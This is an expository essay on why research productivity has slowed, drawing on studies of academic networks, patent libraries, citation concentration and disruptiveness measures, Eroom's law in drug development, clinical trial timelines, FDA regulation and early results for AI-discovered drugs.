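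The 3% is invented, and the record would look the same if computers had contributed nothing. Computers have very likely helped the chip industry a great deal, since nobody could lay out billions of transistors by hand. Other fields need separate estimates of how much computers help and how much harder the work becomes, and the oil study by Thompson and colleagues is a rare attempt to provide both. Oil companies use computers to turn echoes from underground rock into maps that show where to drill. Ten times more computing power raised BP's success rate by 43 percentage points, but with the same computing power the rate fell by 14 points a year as the company used up the easier sites. BP therefore had to double its computing power roughly every year to keep its success rate constant.

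The direction of both effects makes sense, but their size is hard to believe. A fall of 14 points a year would take a success rate of 70% to zero in five years. Computing power and the difficulty of drilling both rose steadily over the period, which makes their effects hard to separate statistically. The estimate also comes from only one company. Thompson and colleagues had planned to include three others but found their data too sparse or unreliable.

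American research spending had been rising since the 1930s without a lasting rise in economic growth. Research productivity was therefore probably falling before electronic computers existed, which gives some further support to the idea that research was getting harder for reasons unrelated to them.

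## The internet and the cost of search and collaboration

The internet makes it easier to find what other people know and to work with colleagues elsewhere. It spread at about the same time as cheap computers, so national records can't separate the two effects. Better evidence comes from natural experiments in which some researchers gained or lost access to information or colleagues.

### Email between universities

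BITNET was an early academic network that offered email and file transfer. The City University of New York and Yale joined first, in May 1981, and most large American universities followed over the next decade. Because they joined in different years, economists can compare early and late adopters.

Agrawal and Goldfarb (2006), in *Restructuring Research*, recorded which of 270 US universities wrote papers together in seven electrical engineering journals between 1981 and 1991. Once both universities in a pair had joined BITNET, they were about 40% more likely to publish together in a given year. There was no clear change if only one had joined. Collaboration began to rise only after both had joined, which makes it less likely that universities joined because they were already working together more. The 40% increase was from a very low level, since only about one pair in 750 published together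 in an average year.

Collaboration grew most, by 133%, between universities with a lot of federal research funding and those with a middling amount. Among these pairs, the effect was strongest for neighbours, such as MIT and Northeastern University in the Boston area. One possible reason is that the richer university had lasers and other expensive equipment, and could now send data to the other for analysis. Neighbours could also meet to work out ideas, so email seems to have added to in-person meetings instead of replacing them.

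As Agrawal and Goldfarb acknowledge, their data can't show whether engineering research sped up. The seven journals had a limited number of pages, so a paper by a new partnership may have replaced someone else's.

Ding, Levin and colleagues (2009) avoided this problem in *The Impact of Information Technology on Scientists' Productivity, Quality and Collaboration Patterns* by following 3,771 life scientists across many journals. On average, BITNET had no clear effect on how much they published. But scientists at universities ranked 26th to 50th published 17% more papers, and women published 13% more. Both groups may have had more to gain, because middle-ranked universities had fewer specialists on site and women often found it harder to move for work. Scientists at the top 25 universities did not publish more, but their papers appeared in journals with an 11% higher average citation rate.

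The published version, *The Impact of Information Technology on Academic Scientists' Productivity and Collaboration Patterns* (2010), uses a smaller sample of 3,114 scientists and does find a positive average effect. That effect is probably not very large, since it depends so much on the choice of sample.

Patents give a further test, since they don't compete for journal pages. *ICT, Collaboration, and Innovation* (Wernsdorf, Nagler and Watzinger, 2022) finds that inventors with university connections patented substantially more after BITNET arrived. The increase came from new teams and from patents closely related to science. Company inventors without university ties did not patent more, so a general boom in university towns is unlikely to explain the increase.

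### Patent libraries

Before the internet, an inventor who wanted to search complete US patents had to go to the patent office in Washington or to one of a few special libraries. In 1975 there were 20 of these libraries, mostly in the Midwest and on the East Coast. The patent office then set out to have at least one in every state and reached that goal in 1997.

Furman, Nagler and Watzinger (2021), in *Disclosure and Subsequent Innovation*, compared the areas within 15 miles of 45 of the new patent libraries with areas around similar libraries in the same state that had no patent collection. Patenting near the new patent libraries rose by about 18% in their preferred estimate and by 8% to 20% in most of the others. Patenting did not clearly fall around the nearest comparison library, so the new patents probably didn't come from inventors who had moved.

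The effect was strongest in chemistry, where a patent shows the exact molecule. In a survey that Furman and colleagues cite, inventors estimated that reading patents saved them an average of 25 hours in chemistry but only 3 in electrical engineering.

Pfizer's antibiotic Zithromax shows how much work a search can save. By 1980 the company had spent six years testing more than 2,000 compounds and was close to giving up. Then its chemists, reading at the patent office, found a Yugoslav company's patent for a molecule with the properties they wanted. Pfizer applied for a patent on a modified version within six months of the original patent's publication. But American regulators did not approve the drug until 1991, so about a decade of other work remained after the search.

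### Losing Google and losing German science

Internet users in China suddenly lost access to Google on 1 June 2014, although scientific websites and databases stayed open. Zheng and Wang (2020), in *Shadow of the great firewall*, compared inventors in China with inventors in nearby places such as Japan, South Korea and Taiwan. After the block, inventors in China drew less on knowledge far from their own field, and the economic value of their inventions fell by about 8%, or $57,000, relative to the others. Inventors with many collaborators changed their habits less, presumably because they could ask people instead.

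Google withdrew some of its services from China in 2010. In *Information accessibility and knowledge creation* (2024), Hussinger and Palladini compare economists in mainland China with economists in Hong Kong and Taiwan. They estimate that mainland economists published 28% less because of the withdrawal, and that those with foreign co-authors published 20% less.

The 28% is hard to believe as the effect of losing Google alone, since economists could still use its Chinese rival Baidu or go directly to journals' websites. Mainland universities were also changing quickly in those years, which makes Hong Kong and Taiwan an imperfect comparison. The direction of the effect is more credible than its size. *Information Accessibility and Corporate Innovation*, by Kong and colleagues, also finds that Google's exit was followed by a lasting decline in innovation among Chinese firms that relied on foreign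 knowledge.

The First World War cut researchers off much more thoroughly. Harvard's librarians stamped each journal issue when it arrived, and *Frontier Knowledge and Scientific Production* (Iaria, Schwarz and Waldinger, 2018) uses the stamps to measure the delay. A leading German chemistry journal took about 26 days to arrive before the war and about 500 days in 1917. After the war, Allied scientists boycotted their German colleagues until 1926, and the journal still took about 100 days to arrive in the early 1920s.

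Citations to recent work from the enemy side fell by about 85% relative to citations to domestic research. Citations to the enemy's prewar papers did not fall in the same way, which suggests that scientists hadn't seen the new papers, not that they refused to cite them. American biochemists, for example, had depended on the enemy's best research much more than American biologists, who relied mainly on domestic research. The biochemists' output fell by about 30% relative to the biologists'.

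The war could have harmed research in other ways. Iaria and colleagues therefore allowed for general changes in each field and on each side, and checked thousands of obituaries to make sure that the scientists who lost access weren't more likely to have died. Their results also held when they excluded chemists, many of whom had been developing weapons. But the break ended personal contact as well as journal deliveries. Scientists held 443 large international congresses between 1900 and 1914, but only seven between 1915 and 1918. The 30% is therefore the effect of losing both journals and contact with colleagues.

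| Event | Change in access | Estimated effect |
|---|---|---|
| BITNET, 1980s | Email and file transfer between two universities | 40% more collaboration in engineering, and 133% more between top and middle-ranked universities |
| BITNET, 1980s | Email and file transfer for a life scientist | 17% more papers at universities ranked 26th to 50th, with no clear average effect in the larger sample |
| Patent libraries, 1975–1997 | Complete patents within about 15 miles instead of a long trip | 18% more local patents |
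| Google's withdrawal from China, 2010 | Loss of some Google services | 28% fewer papers by economists |
| Google blocked in China, 2014 | Loss of all Google services, with databases still open | 8% lower value of inventions |
| Break in scientific exchange after 1914 | Delay of a German journal rises from 26 to 500 days, and most congresses stop | 30% lower output by US biochemists relative to biologists |

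### From a local gain to the world total

Better access can raise output in one place by helping people catch up with work done elsewhere. Furman and colleagues estimated how much of the patent libraries' effect came from this catching up by looking at the words in each patent. Almost 80% of the increase came from patents with words that were new to the area but had already appeared in patents from other parts of the country. The number of patents with words that no US patent had used before did not increase.

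That last result is uncertain. Such patents are rare, and the estimate is consistent with anything from a fall of more than half to a rise of about a third. An invention can also be original without a new word. Still, most of the measured gain came from the spread of existing knowledge, as with printed business manuals.

Even under generous assumptions, the national effect is modest. If the whole country had gained 18% over the 22 years of the libraries' expansion, and the extra patents were as valuable as any others, patenting would have grown about 0.8 percentage points a year faster in that period and then returned to its old growth rate. A gain of that size would be hard to see in fields where research productivity was falling by several percent a year.

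The local effect of a patent library could also shrink while inventors still benefited from access to patents. Furman, Nagler and Watzinger (2018), an earlier version of the library study, reports that new patent libraries stopped making a difference once the internet arrived, presumably because inventors everywhere could then search patents from their desks.

The First World War provides better evidence about original research. Scientists who lost access to the other side's best work wrote fewer papers that introduced new scientific terms, and less of their research led to Nobel Prize nominations. But the world probably lost less than 30% of its biochemistry. Germans would have made some of the discoveries that Americans missed, and American biologists may have filled some of the journal pages that biochemists left empty.

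Iaria and colleagues also found that scientists who relied on the most-cited 1% of research lost at least twice as much output as those who relied on the top 3%. Much of the benefit of access therefore comes from a few papers. Scientists in 1917 had difficulty getting hold of these papers, but now that nearly everything is online, the difficulty is finding them among the millions published each year.

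### Attention in large fields

A researcher who reads 200 papers a year can cover a fifth of a field that publishes 1,000, but only 0.2% of one that publishes 100,000. Chu and Evans (2021), in *Slowed canonical progress in large fields of science*, argue that this makes it harder for new ideas to catch on. Readers short of time fall back on well-known papers, and new papers arrive so quickly that none gets attention for long enough to spread.

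They tested this on 90 million papers in 241 subjects. In electrical engineering, the most-cited 1% of papers received 8.6% of citations when the field published about 10,000 papers a year and 16.7% when it published 100,000. The share going to the less-cited half fell from 44% to just over 20%. The leading papers also became harder to displace. Across all subjects, the correlation between one year's ranking of the 50 most-cited papers and the next year's was 0.25 in fields with 1,000 papers a year and 0.74 in fields with 100,000.

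Some of this stability may come from the wider gaps between citation counts in large fields. In a small field, a few citations may separate the 10th most-cited paper from the 40th, so chance reorders the list every year. Large fields also tend to be older, with more settled foundations. Chu and Evans find that size matters even after they account for the passage of time, but they say they cannot rule out other causes. A stable list also doesn't prove that progress has slowed, since researchers may keep citing a standard method while they make discoveries with it.

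Peer review, in which other researchers assess a paper before a journal publishes it, also depends on people's attention. BITNET could deliver a manuscript almost at once, but the engineering journals in Agrawal and Goldfarb's study typically took about six months to publish it. A growing field has more reviewers as well as more authors, so they can in principle share the work, but no reviewer can know all of a very large field. Chu and Evans suggest that overloaded reviewers judge an unfamiliar idea by its connection to famous papers, which encourages authors to stay close to those papers.

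Reading and judging are cognitive steps, so a machine that could do them well might relieve this bottleneck, but one that only wrote more papers would make it worse. AI-written papers and proofs awaiting review are already adding to it.

### The burden of knowledge

The internet lets researchers find a paper in seconds, but they may still need years of study to understand it. In *The Burden of Knowledge and the "Death of the Renaissance Man"* (2009), Benjamin Jones argued that each generation of researchers has more to learn before it can add anything new. People can respond by training for longer or by specialising more narrowly. If they specialise, they need larger teams to cover the same range of knowledge.

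Jones found all three trends in data on American inventors, who had become older at their first invention, narrower in their expertise and more likely to work in teams. Inventors in fields with a deeper stock of knowledge also specialised more and relied more on teams, as his argument predicts. But they weren't much older at their first invention than inventors in other fields. Jones suggested that this is because they make up for the extra learning by specialising.

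Scientific teams have grown too. Ding and colleagues cite a study of about 13 million papers in which the average number of authors rose from 1.9 in 1955 to 3.5 in 2000. The growth began well before email, so cheaper communication can't be the only cause. Shared equipment can't be the only cause either, since teams grew even in mathematics. Part of the increase may come from changing customs about who is named as an author.

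Email probably made this division of labour easier. Among the leading US research universities, the average distance between co-authors rose from 78 miles in 1981 to 159 miles in 1999. But larger teams have more to coordinate, because two people have only one working relationship to maintain, while four have six. As knowledge grew, researchers needed more of these relationships, even though the internet made each one easier to maintain.

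### The dispute over disruptive papers

If researchers have to specialise more and keep returning to famous papers, they might produce fewer ideas that change a field's direction. Park, Leahey and Funk reported such a decline in *Papers and patents are becoming less disruptive over time* (2023). They used a score based on how later papers cite a given paper and the works in its reference list:

disruption = (a − b)/(a + b + c)

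Here a is the number of later papers that cite the paper but none of its references, b the number that cite both, and c the number that cite only its references. The score is close to 1 if everyone cites a new theory and stops citing the work it built on, and close to −1 if everyone cites the two together. With a = 6, b = 2 and c = 12, for example, the score is 0.2.

Across 45 million papers, the average disruptiveness score fell by more than 90% between 1945 and 2010 in every broad field studied. But the number of highly disruptive papers stayed about the same, so the average fell mainly because they became a smaller share of a growing total.

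Holst and colleagues (2024), in *Dataset Artefacts are the Hidden Drivers of the Declining Disruptiveness in Science*, traced the decline to missing data. The database listed some papers with no references. For those papers b and c are both zero, so a single citation gives them the maximum score of 1. Most of them did have references that the database had failed to record, and such gaps were more common for older papers. A plotting mistake had also left the papers with no recorded references out of the charts that would have revealed the problem.

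Missing references alone can produce a large apparent decline. Suppose the true average score is always zero, but the database lacks references for 30% of papers from one year and 3% from a much later one. The measured average would fall from 0.30 to 0.03, a 90% drop.

Park, Leahey and Funk replied in *Robust Evidence for Declining Disruptiveness* (2025) that the decline remains statistically significant without these papers and is still large enough to matter. They also objected that their critics had used a different database, with nearly three times as many papers lacking references. Statistical significance is a weak defence, because with millions of papers even a tiny decline would be significant. The score probably did fall, but by much less than the original figures showed.

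Even a real fall in the score might not mean that ideas had become less original. Papers now have longer reference lists, so later papers are more likely to cite something on those lists, which raises b and c and lowers the score. Chu and Evans used the same score to estimate that the share of papers with a positive score falls from 49% in fields with 1,000 papers a year to 13% in fields with 100,000, so that estimate may have similar problems. Their findings on how citations are distributed don't depend on the score. The reported decline also began decades before the internet, so it is poor evidence that easier search and collaboration made science less original.

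## Experiments and regulation in drug development

Drug researchers gained more from cheap calculation and laboratory automation than most scientists did. *When Quality Beats Quantity* (Scannell and Bosley, 2016) lists some of the improvements. During the 1980s and 1990s, the number of drug-like molecules a chemist could make in a year rose perhaps 800-fold. DNA sequencing has become more than a billion times faster since the 1970s, and working out a protein's shape from X-rays takes less than a thousandth of the labour it took 50 years earlier. But between 1950 and 2010, the number of new drugs per dollar of research fell roughly a hundredfold.

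### Eroom's law

*Diagnosing the decline in pharmaceutical R&D efficiency* (2012), by Jack Scannell and three co-authors, found that drug companies' research spending had yielded fewer and fewer new medicines since 1950. After adjusting for inflation, the number of approvals that a given sum led to at the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had halved about every nine years. Scannell and his co-authors called this trend Eroom's law, after Moore's Law with "Moore" spelled backwards.

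Bloom and colleagues found a fivefold drop since 1970, which is smaller than Eroom's law implies. This is partly because they adjusted spending for wages, which rose faster than general prices, and partly because their period includes some better years after 2010.

The 2012 paper proposed four main causes. The first is the "better than the Beatles" problem. New pop songs would struggle if they all had to be better than the Beatles and the old records were free. New drugs face similar competition because old ones become cheap when their patents expire but work as well as ever. Scannell notes in *Eroom's Law and the decline in the productivity of biopharmaceutical R&D* that generics made up about a third of US prescriptions in 1994 and now make up more than 90%.

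The second proposed cause is the "cautious regulator". Each scandal over an unsafe drug leads to stricter rules, which regulators rarely relax. The third is a tendency to "throw money at it". Companies that expected large rewards for being first hired more people and started more projects. The fourth is a bias toward basic research and brute force. Companies came to rely on picking a single molecule in the body as a target and screening huge numbers of compounds against it, and they overestimated how often this would lead to a useful medicine.

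The paper did not measure how much each cause contributed. Two of the causes have little to do with slow research. Competition from effective older drugs is a result of earlier success, and wasteful spending lowers the number of drugs per dollar even if laboratories work no more slowly.

The decline stopped around 2010. The FDA had been approving 20 to 30 new drugs a year, and that number then roughly doubled. The FDA's *Advancing Health Through Innovation* (2026) counts 46 approvals in 2025, close to the average for the past decade, when yearly totals ranged from 22 to 59. Scannell considers the recovery modest compared with the earlier fall. Half of the drugs approved in 2025 were for rare diseases, defined in the United States as those affecting fewer than 200,000 people, so a typical new drug now has fewer potential patients.

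### Screening more compounds with a poor model

Before testing a drug in people, researchers try it on a model, such as a dish of cells or a mouse with a similar disease. Scannell and Bosley argue that these models have become the main constraint on drug development. They define a model's predictive validity as the correlation between how candidates perform in the model and how they would perform in patients. A correlation of 1 means the model ranks candidates perfectly, and 0 means it ranks them no better than chance.

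Suppose one compound in 100 would work in patients, and a company takes only the best scorers into trials. The table shows the chance that a compound it picks will work. These figures are calculated with Scannell and Bosley's model, in which compounds' scores and their performance in patients both follow a bell curve.

| Compounds screened for each one picked | Correlation 0.2 | Correlation 0.4 | Correlation 0.5 | Correlation 0.8 |
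|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 5% | 14% | 23% | 72% |
| 10,000 | 6% | 21% | 35% | 91% |
| 100,000 | 7% | 28% | 46% | 98% |

If results in mice have a correlation of 0.2 with results in patients, screening a hundred times as many compounds raises the chance of success only from 5% to 7%, because the company mostly gets better at finding compounds that work in mice. With a correlation of 0.4, screening ten times as many compounds helps slightly less than raising the correlation to 0.5. Scannell and Bosley suspect that most people in drug discovery would consider a difference of 0.1 too small to notice but would be very pleased to screen ten times as many compounds.

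Adding more mediocre tests doesn't solve the problem either. In one of their examples, a tenth of all candidates are good, and each test passes the top tenth. A single test with a correlation of 0.9 needs 14 candidates to find one good one. Three tests in a row with correlations of 0.6 need 70, because each test also rejects some good candidates.

Scannell and Bosley suggest that models became worse while the rest of biology improved because researchers used up the good ones. Infected animals were a reliable guide to which antibiotics would work in people, and animals with high blood pressure were similarly useful. The resulting drugs were so good that companies had little reason to look for more. They moved on to diseases such as Alzheimer's and advanced cancers, where the models are poor but remain in use because nobody has anything better. In the 1950s researchers also tried many compounds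 on patients at an early stage. Testing on patients is the best way to learn how a drug works in people, but some of these experiments would horrify doctors today.

This could explain why enormous gains in screening produced so little, but it is still a hypothesis. To measure a model's predictive validity properly, researchers would have to give patients many compounds that failed in the model, which nobody can do, so estimates are educated guesses at best. The recovery since 2010 gives the idea some support, because it has been strongest for rare diseases and cancers with a simple genetic cause, for which researchers can build more faithful models.

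If Scannell and Bosley are right, experiments can hold back a laboratory even when it runs them very quickly. Better reasoning might help researchers design more realistic models, but they would still have to check those models against results in patients. Money is another obstacle. A company can patent a new molecule, but if it builds a better model and uses it to discover how to treat a disease, competitors can copy the approach as soon as the first trials succeed. Scannell thinks companies therefore invest too much in new chemistry and too little in finding out whether it will help patients.

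### From first idea to approval

Clinical trials usually have three phases. Phase I tests safety and dose in 20 to 100 people. Phase II looks for signs that the drug works in up to several hundred patients. Phase III compares it with a placebo or an existing treatment in 300 to 3,000 patients. Steven Paul and colleagues, then at the drug company Eli Lilly, estimated the time and cost of each stage in *How to improve R&D productivity* (2010), using industry benchmarks and Lilly's records.

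| Stage | Years | Candidates that pass | Cost per approved drug |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discovery and design | 4.5 | 51% | $674 million |
| Animal and other safety tests | 1.0 | 69% | $150 million |
| Phase I | 1.5 | 54% | $273 million |
| Phase II | 2.5 | 34% | $319 million |
| Phase III | 2.5 | 70% | $314 million |
| Application and review | 1.5 | 91% | $48 million |
| Total | 13.5 | 4% | $1,778 million |

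Drug development costs include spending on failed candidates and the return that investors could have earned elsewhere while they waited. Counting this lost return makes the early stages look more expensive, because money spent then is tied up longest. If it is left out, trials account for almost two thirds of the total. Development times also vary by disease. *Big Data and Artificial Intelligence in Cancer Drug Discovery* cites an estimate of 10.8 years for the three phases of cancer trials alone.

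If discovery and design took no time at all, the average drug would arrive 1.5 times as fast. If the application and review stage were removed instead, it would arrive only 1.1 times as fast. Choosing better candidates could matter more than either change. If 68% of drugs passed Phase II instead of 34%, the same number of Phase II trials would produce twice as many approved drugs, though each drug would take as long as before.

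### Waiting for outcomes and for patients

How long a trial takes depends partly on biology. Suppose researchers need to see 300 deaths to tell whether a drug prolongs life, and they enrol 1,000 patients. The trial takes one year if 30% of the patients die each year, but nearly 12 years if 3% do. At the lower death rate, the researchers could still finish in a year by enrolling 10,000 patients, but they would have to recruit and pay for the extra 9,000. This works only if the drug acts quickly. Testing a drug that prevents dementia after ten years of use takes ten years, however many people take part.

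*What are the limits to biomedical research acceleration through general-purpose AI?* (Hebenstreit, Convalexius and colleagues, 2025) shows how biological delays can take up most of a project's time when everything else speeds up. Its example is a hypothetical three-year laboratory project with 24 months of thinking and 12 months of physical work, including three months of waiting for living things. If AI made the thinking 100 times faster and robots made the rest of the physical work 25 times faster, the project would take 3.6 months. The biological wait would still be three months, but its share of the project would rise from 8% to more than 80%. In a trial of a heart drug, the wait lasts years, so the overall gain would be much smaller.

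Recruitment depends partly on organisation, because a company has to find hospitals, negotiate contracts, train staff and persuade patients to join. IQVIA Institute's *Stabilization and improvement seen in multiple key biopharma R&D metrics* (2025) describes enrolment as the largest opportunity to shorten trials. Better searches of medical records could help companies find suitable patients, but many trials need the same patients, and people with a rare disease may be scattered across several countries.

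Drug development also slows between trials, while companies analyse results, raise money and plan the next study. According to IQVIA Institute's *Global R&D Trends 2026* (2026), these gaps grew by three months in 2025. AI could shorten the cognitive part of this work, but much of the time is spent waiting for other people. Hebenstreit and colleagues cite average ethics committee approval times of 50 to 138 days. They also cite a study in which peer review of scientific papers took 17 weeks, although each reviewer spent only about six hours per round.

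### What regulators add

Regulators affect the timetable by taking time to review an application, usually 10 to 12 months at the FDA, and by deciding how much evidence a company must collect before applying. Review time is easy to measure. The FDA approved 85% of the new drugs of 2025 without sending the application back for more information, so repeated reviews do not commonly delay drugs that succeed. The effect of the evidence requirements is harder to measure, because a careful company would run some trials even if nobody required them.

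American drug companies already had to prove that a new drug was safe, and a 1962 law required them to prove that it worked too. In the classic study of the law, *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation* (1973), the economist Sam Peltzman reported that about 42 new drugs a year entered the market between 1951 and 1962, but only 16 a year between 1963 and 1970. He used the earlier relationship between sales and new drugs to estimate how many would have appeared without the law, and found no other reason for the fall. He concluded that patients lost far more from missing out on good drugs than they gained from avoiding useless ones.

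Critics pointed out that the number of new drugs had begun to fall before the law passed. Henry Grabowski, John Vernon and Lacy Glenn Thomas (1978) compared the United States with Britain, which did not require proof of effectiveness until the 1970s. During the 1960s, the number of new drugs per unit of research spending fell about sixfold in the United States and threefold in Britain. This suggests the law roughly doubled the cost of a new drug and something else caused the rest of the decline. The comparison may understate the law's effect, because British companies that hoped to sell in America had to meet American standards.

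A doubling of cost is large, but it accounts for only one of the nearly seven halvings in Eroom's law. Later rules may have contributed to others. The legislation was also meant to keep useless drugs off the market, but their absence appears as a loss in a count of new drugs.

Evidence standards can also influence which drugs companies try to develop. A company normally files for a patent before trials begin, and the patent lasts 20 years, so a long trial leaves less time to sell the drug without competition. A trial in patients with advanced prostate cancer may follow them for about a year, whereas one in patients whose cancer has not spread may take a decade or more. *Do Firms Underinvest in Long-Term Research?* (Eric Budish, Benjamin Roin and Heidi Williams, 2015) found that, across cancer types and stages, each additional ten percentage points in the five-year survival rate went with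 8.7% fewer trials.

Budish and colleagues tested whether companies avoid early cancers because the science is harder or because patients already do well. They looked at blood cancers, for which the FDA has long accepted a surrogate endpoint, an early sign that stands in for survival, such as the disappearance of cancer cells from the blood. Trials of drugs for these cancers can be short even when patients live for a long time, and research on them did not decline as survival rose. Publicly funded trials also avoided long-lived patients less than company trials did.

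This is strong evidence that long trials discourage research. Budish and colleagues estimate that Americans diagnosed with cancer in 2003 lost about 890,000 years of life because of the missing research, but that figure depends on a guess about how well drugs that nobody developed would have worked. The FDA is only part of the cause. Trials are long because some cancers progress slowly and the FDA asks for proof that patients live longer, and under patent law companies lose protected time while they wait. Longer protection for drugs that need long trials would encourage more research without lowering the standard of evidence.

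Medical devices provide a more direct test of deregulation. The FDA puts devices into three classes by risk and sometimes moves a type of device into a lower class. *Regulating the Innovators* (Parker Rogers, 2023) compares these devices with similar ones whose class did not change. When devices moved from the highest class to the middle one, companies no longer needed full approval and usually had only to show that a new product was similar to an existing one. Patent applications and submissions to the FDA rose by about 200% relative to the comparison group. Small and inexperienced companies responded most.

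Rogers found no measurable rise in deaths and serious injuries from these devices, and some deregulated types became safer. One possible reason is that full FDA approval protects manufacturers from many lawsuits, so companies had to take more care once they lost that protection. But the FDA presumably chose to deregulate devices it had come to understand well and considered fairly safe. The results are a good reason to review old rules as experience accumulates, but they are much weaker evidence about a new drug that affects the whole body and whose harms may take years to appear.

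### The case for requiring proof

American drug regulation grew out of disasters. In 1937 a company sold an antibacterial drug dissolved in a poisonous solvent without testing the mixture, which killed more than 100 people, many of them children. Congress responded by requiring evidence of safety. Around 1960 that rule allowed an FDA reviewer, Frances Kelsey, to hold up thalidomide, a sedative that caused severe birth defects in more than 10,000 children worldwide. The case is good evidence for the value of safety review, but weaker evidence for the 1962 effectiveness requirement that Peltzman studied, even though the thalidomide scandal persuaded Congress to pass it.

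The need for proof of effectiveness became clearer when the FDA applied the new standard to drugs it had approved between 1938 and 1962. By 1984 it had dealt with 3,443 products and found 1,051 of them, or about 30%, ineffective. Doctors had been prescribing these drugs for years, but experience alone often can't reveal that a drug is useless, because many patients recover anyway and others get worse despite good treatment.

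Surrogate endpoints can also mislead. People who have irregular heartbeats after a heart attack are more likely to die, so in the 1980s doctors gave many of them drugs that made the heartbeat regular. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial then tested two such drugs, encainide and flecainide, against a placebo. The drugs improved the surrogate endpoint, a regular heartbeat, but more than doubled the death rate. Over an average of ten months, 63 of the 755 patients on the drugs died, compared with 26 of the 743 on the placebo.

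A surrogate endpoint is a model, so its value, like that of a mouse or a dish of cells, depends on its predictive validity. Good surrogates shorten blood cancer trials by years. But a plausible surrogate in heart disease led doctors to harm their patients, and they found out only through a trial that counted deaths. Nobody could have worked out from what cardiologists knew at the time whether that surrogate was reliable.

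The trials that regulators require are also research. According to Paul and colleagues, two thirds of the drugs that enter Phase II fail there, after their developers have spent years and large sums on them. If these trials were not required, patients would take many of the drugs that now fail, and other researchers would not learn which approaches to abandon. Looser rules could therefore lead to more new products but slow the growth of medical knowledge.

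### Reforms in 2025 and 2026

Regulators have recently tried to shorten both reviews and trials. In 2025 the FDA introduced a priority voucher intended to cut reviews from 10–12 months to one or two. The FDA's first decision under the voucher programme helped bring back a form of Augmentin, an old antibiotic, to relieve shortages. Saving ten months would make the 13.5-year path estimated by Paul and colleagues about 7% faster, which matters to waiting patients but does little for the overall pace of research.

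Changing the evidence required for approval could save more time. In early 2026 the FDA's leaders announced that they would normally require one large trial with supporting evidence, instead of two trials. The change is smaller than it sounds. Nicholas Downing and colleagues (2014) found that more than a third of approvals between 2005 and 2012 already rested on a single main trial. The FDA has also proposed a route for treatments designed for one person's mutation, which cannot be tested in a conventional trial. Approval would rely on a well-understood mechanism and results from a few patients.

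Other reforms concern earlier steps. In April 2025 the FDA published a plan to replace much of the animal testing of antibody drugs with human cells and computer predictions. This would save time and money, but if Scannell and Bosley are right, its main effect will depend on whether the replacements predict human responses better than animals do. Britain revised its rules for clinical trials in April 2026 and wants to cut the time needed to set one up from about 250 days to 150.

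It is too early to see results from most of these changes. Roland (2026), in *IQVIA Institute's Global R&D Trends 2026 Report Finds Credible Signal*, reports that clinical development as a whole took as long in 2025 as at any point in the past decade. This was largely because enrolment was slow and the gaps between trials grew longer, and faster reviews would not shorten either.

### AI-discovered drugs in trials

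Companies have used AI to choose biological targets and design molecules, and some of the resulting drugs have reached patients. The most widely cited count is by Jayatunga and colleagues, who studied more than 100 companies built around AI. *The Omics-Driven Machine Learning Path to Cost-Effective Precision Medicine* gives the numbers behind their percentages. Roland provides newer figures for small drug companies for the most recent three years.

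| Phase | AI-discovered drugs to 2023 | AI-enabled drugs at small companies | Drugs in general |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | 21 of 24 succeeded (88%) | 75% | 40–65% |
| II | 4 of 10 succeeded (40%) | About the same as at similar companies | About 40% |
| III | Too few results | Too few results | 70% in Paul and colleagues' estimates |

*Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology*, a review from October 2026, offers a natural explanation for the difference between the first two phases. Phase I mostly tests the molecule, including whether the body tolerates it and how long it stays in the blood. Phase II tests whether acting on the chosen target helps patients. AI seems to have produced better molecules but not yet better hypotheses about disease. Scannell expected this because the models that fail to predict human responses also supply much of the data that AI systems learn from.

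The samples are small, however. With 4 successes out of 10, the true Phase II rate could plausibly be between 12% and 74%, so AI may already have improved it a good deal or made it worse. The Phase I result is firmer, at 68% to 97%. *A Risk-Tiered Validation Framework for Artificial Intelligence in Drug Discovery* also points out that many of the outcomes come from the companies themselves and that "AI-discovered" can mean anything from help with one step to an entire discovery process. Companies may also have picked easier problems. *Big Data and Artificial Intelligence in Cancer Drug Discovery* cites the objection that most AI programmes work on well-known biology and familiar chemistry, where safety problems are less likely anyway.

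Even a real improvement in Phase I has a limited effect. If the pass rate rose from Paul and colleagues' 54% to 75% and nothing else changed, the same number of drugs entering trials would lead to about 1.4 times as many approvals, but companies would also have to pay for 1.4 times as many Phase II and Phase III trials. Roland found no industry-wide improvement in success rates in the latest year.

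In one case, Insilico Medicine used AI both to choose the target and to design the molecule for rentosertib, a drug for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, which scars the lungs. Hebenstreit and colleagues report that the company took 18 months to get from the start of discovery to a candidate ready for safety testing, which normally takes at least five or six years. Cutting four years from a 13.5-year process would make it about 1.4 times as fast.

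Rentosertib then had to go through ordinary trials. *Redefining drug discovery* describes a Phase II study of 71 patients at 21 sites in China, in which patients tolerated the drug well and higher doses appeared to work better. After 12 weeks, lung capacity rose by an average of 98 millilitres in the highest-dose group and fell by 20 in the placebo group. This is encouraging because the disease usually reduces lung capacity, but each of those groups had fewer than 20 patients.

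Other drugs have failed for familiar reasons. *AI in Drug Discovery* reports that Recursion's REC-994 showed limited efficacy, and that Exscientia stopped work on a cancer drug after a competitor's results suggested the approach would not work. Exscientia's design software could not have prevented this failure, because the problem was the drug's target.

As of October 2026, the FDA had not fully approved any AI-discovered drug, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *AI drug pipeline tracker*. The closest to approval is zasocitinib, a psoriasis pill that succeeded in Phase III and is due for an FDA decision in early 2027. Whether it counts as AI-discovered is disputed, because its discoverer, Nimbus, combined machine learning with physics-based simulation. Zasocitinib also acts on TYK2, a protein that an approved psoriasis drug already targets, so its success would be stronger evidence that computers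 can design good molecules than that they can find new ways to treat disease.

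## Capital, skilled making and reorganisation

Most inventions outside medicine need no clinical trial, but someone still has to pay for them, build them accurately and fit them into existing work, which can take years. James Watt had the decisive idea for his steam engine in 1765, but his first customers' engines did not start work until 1776. Letters and contracts survive from most of the years between, so we can estimate what caused the delay.

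### Watt's eleven years

In 1765 British mines still pumped out water with the type of engine Thomas Newcomen had introduced in 1712. Steam filled a cylinder, a spray of cold water condensed it, and outside air pressure pushed a piston into the resulting vacuum. The spray also cooled the cylinder, so the next charge of steam had to reheat it. James Watt, an instrument maker at Glasgow's university, investigated this waste of heat after he was asked to repair a model engine in the winter of 1763–64. According to *James Watt* in Grace's Guide, about 80% of the heat went into warming the cylinder. He solved this by condensing the steam in a separate vessel, which could stay cold while the cylinder stayed hot.

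Tann (2004), in *Watt, James*, quotes Watt's recollection that once he had thought of the separate condenser, the rest of the invention was complete in his mind within a day or two. He had taken little more than a year to get from the broken model to that idea. If the idea had come immediately, the process from model to working engines would have been only about 1.1 times as fast.

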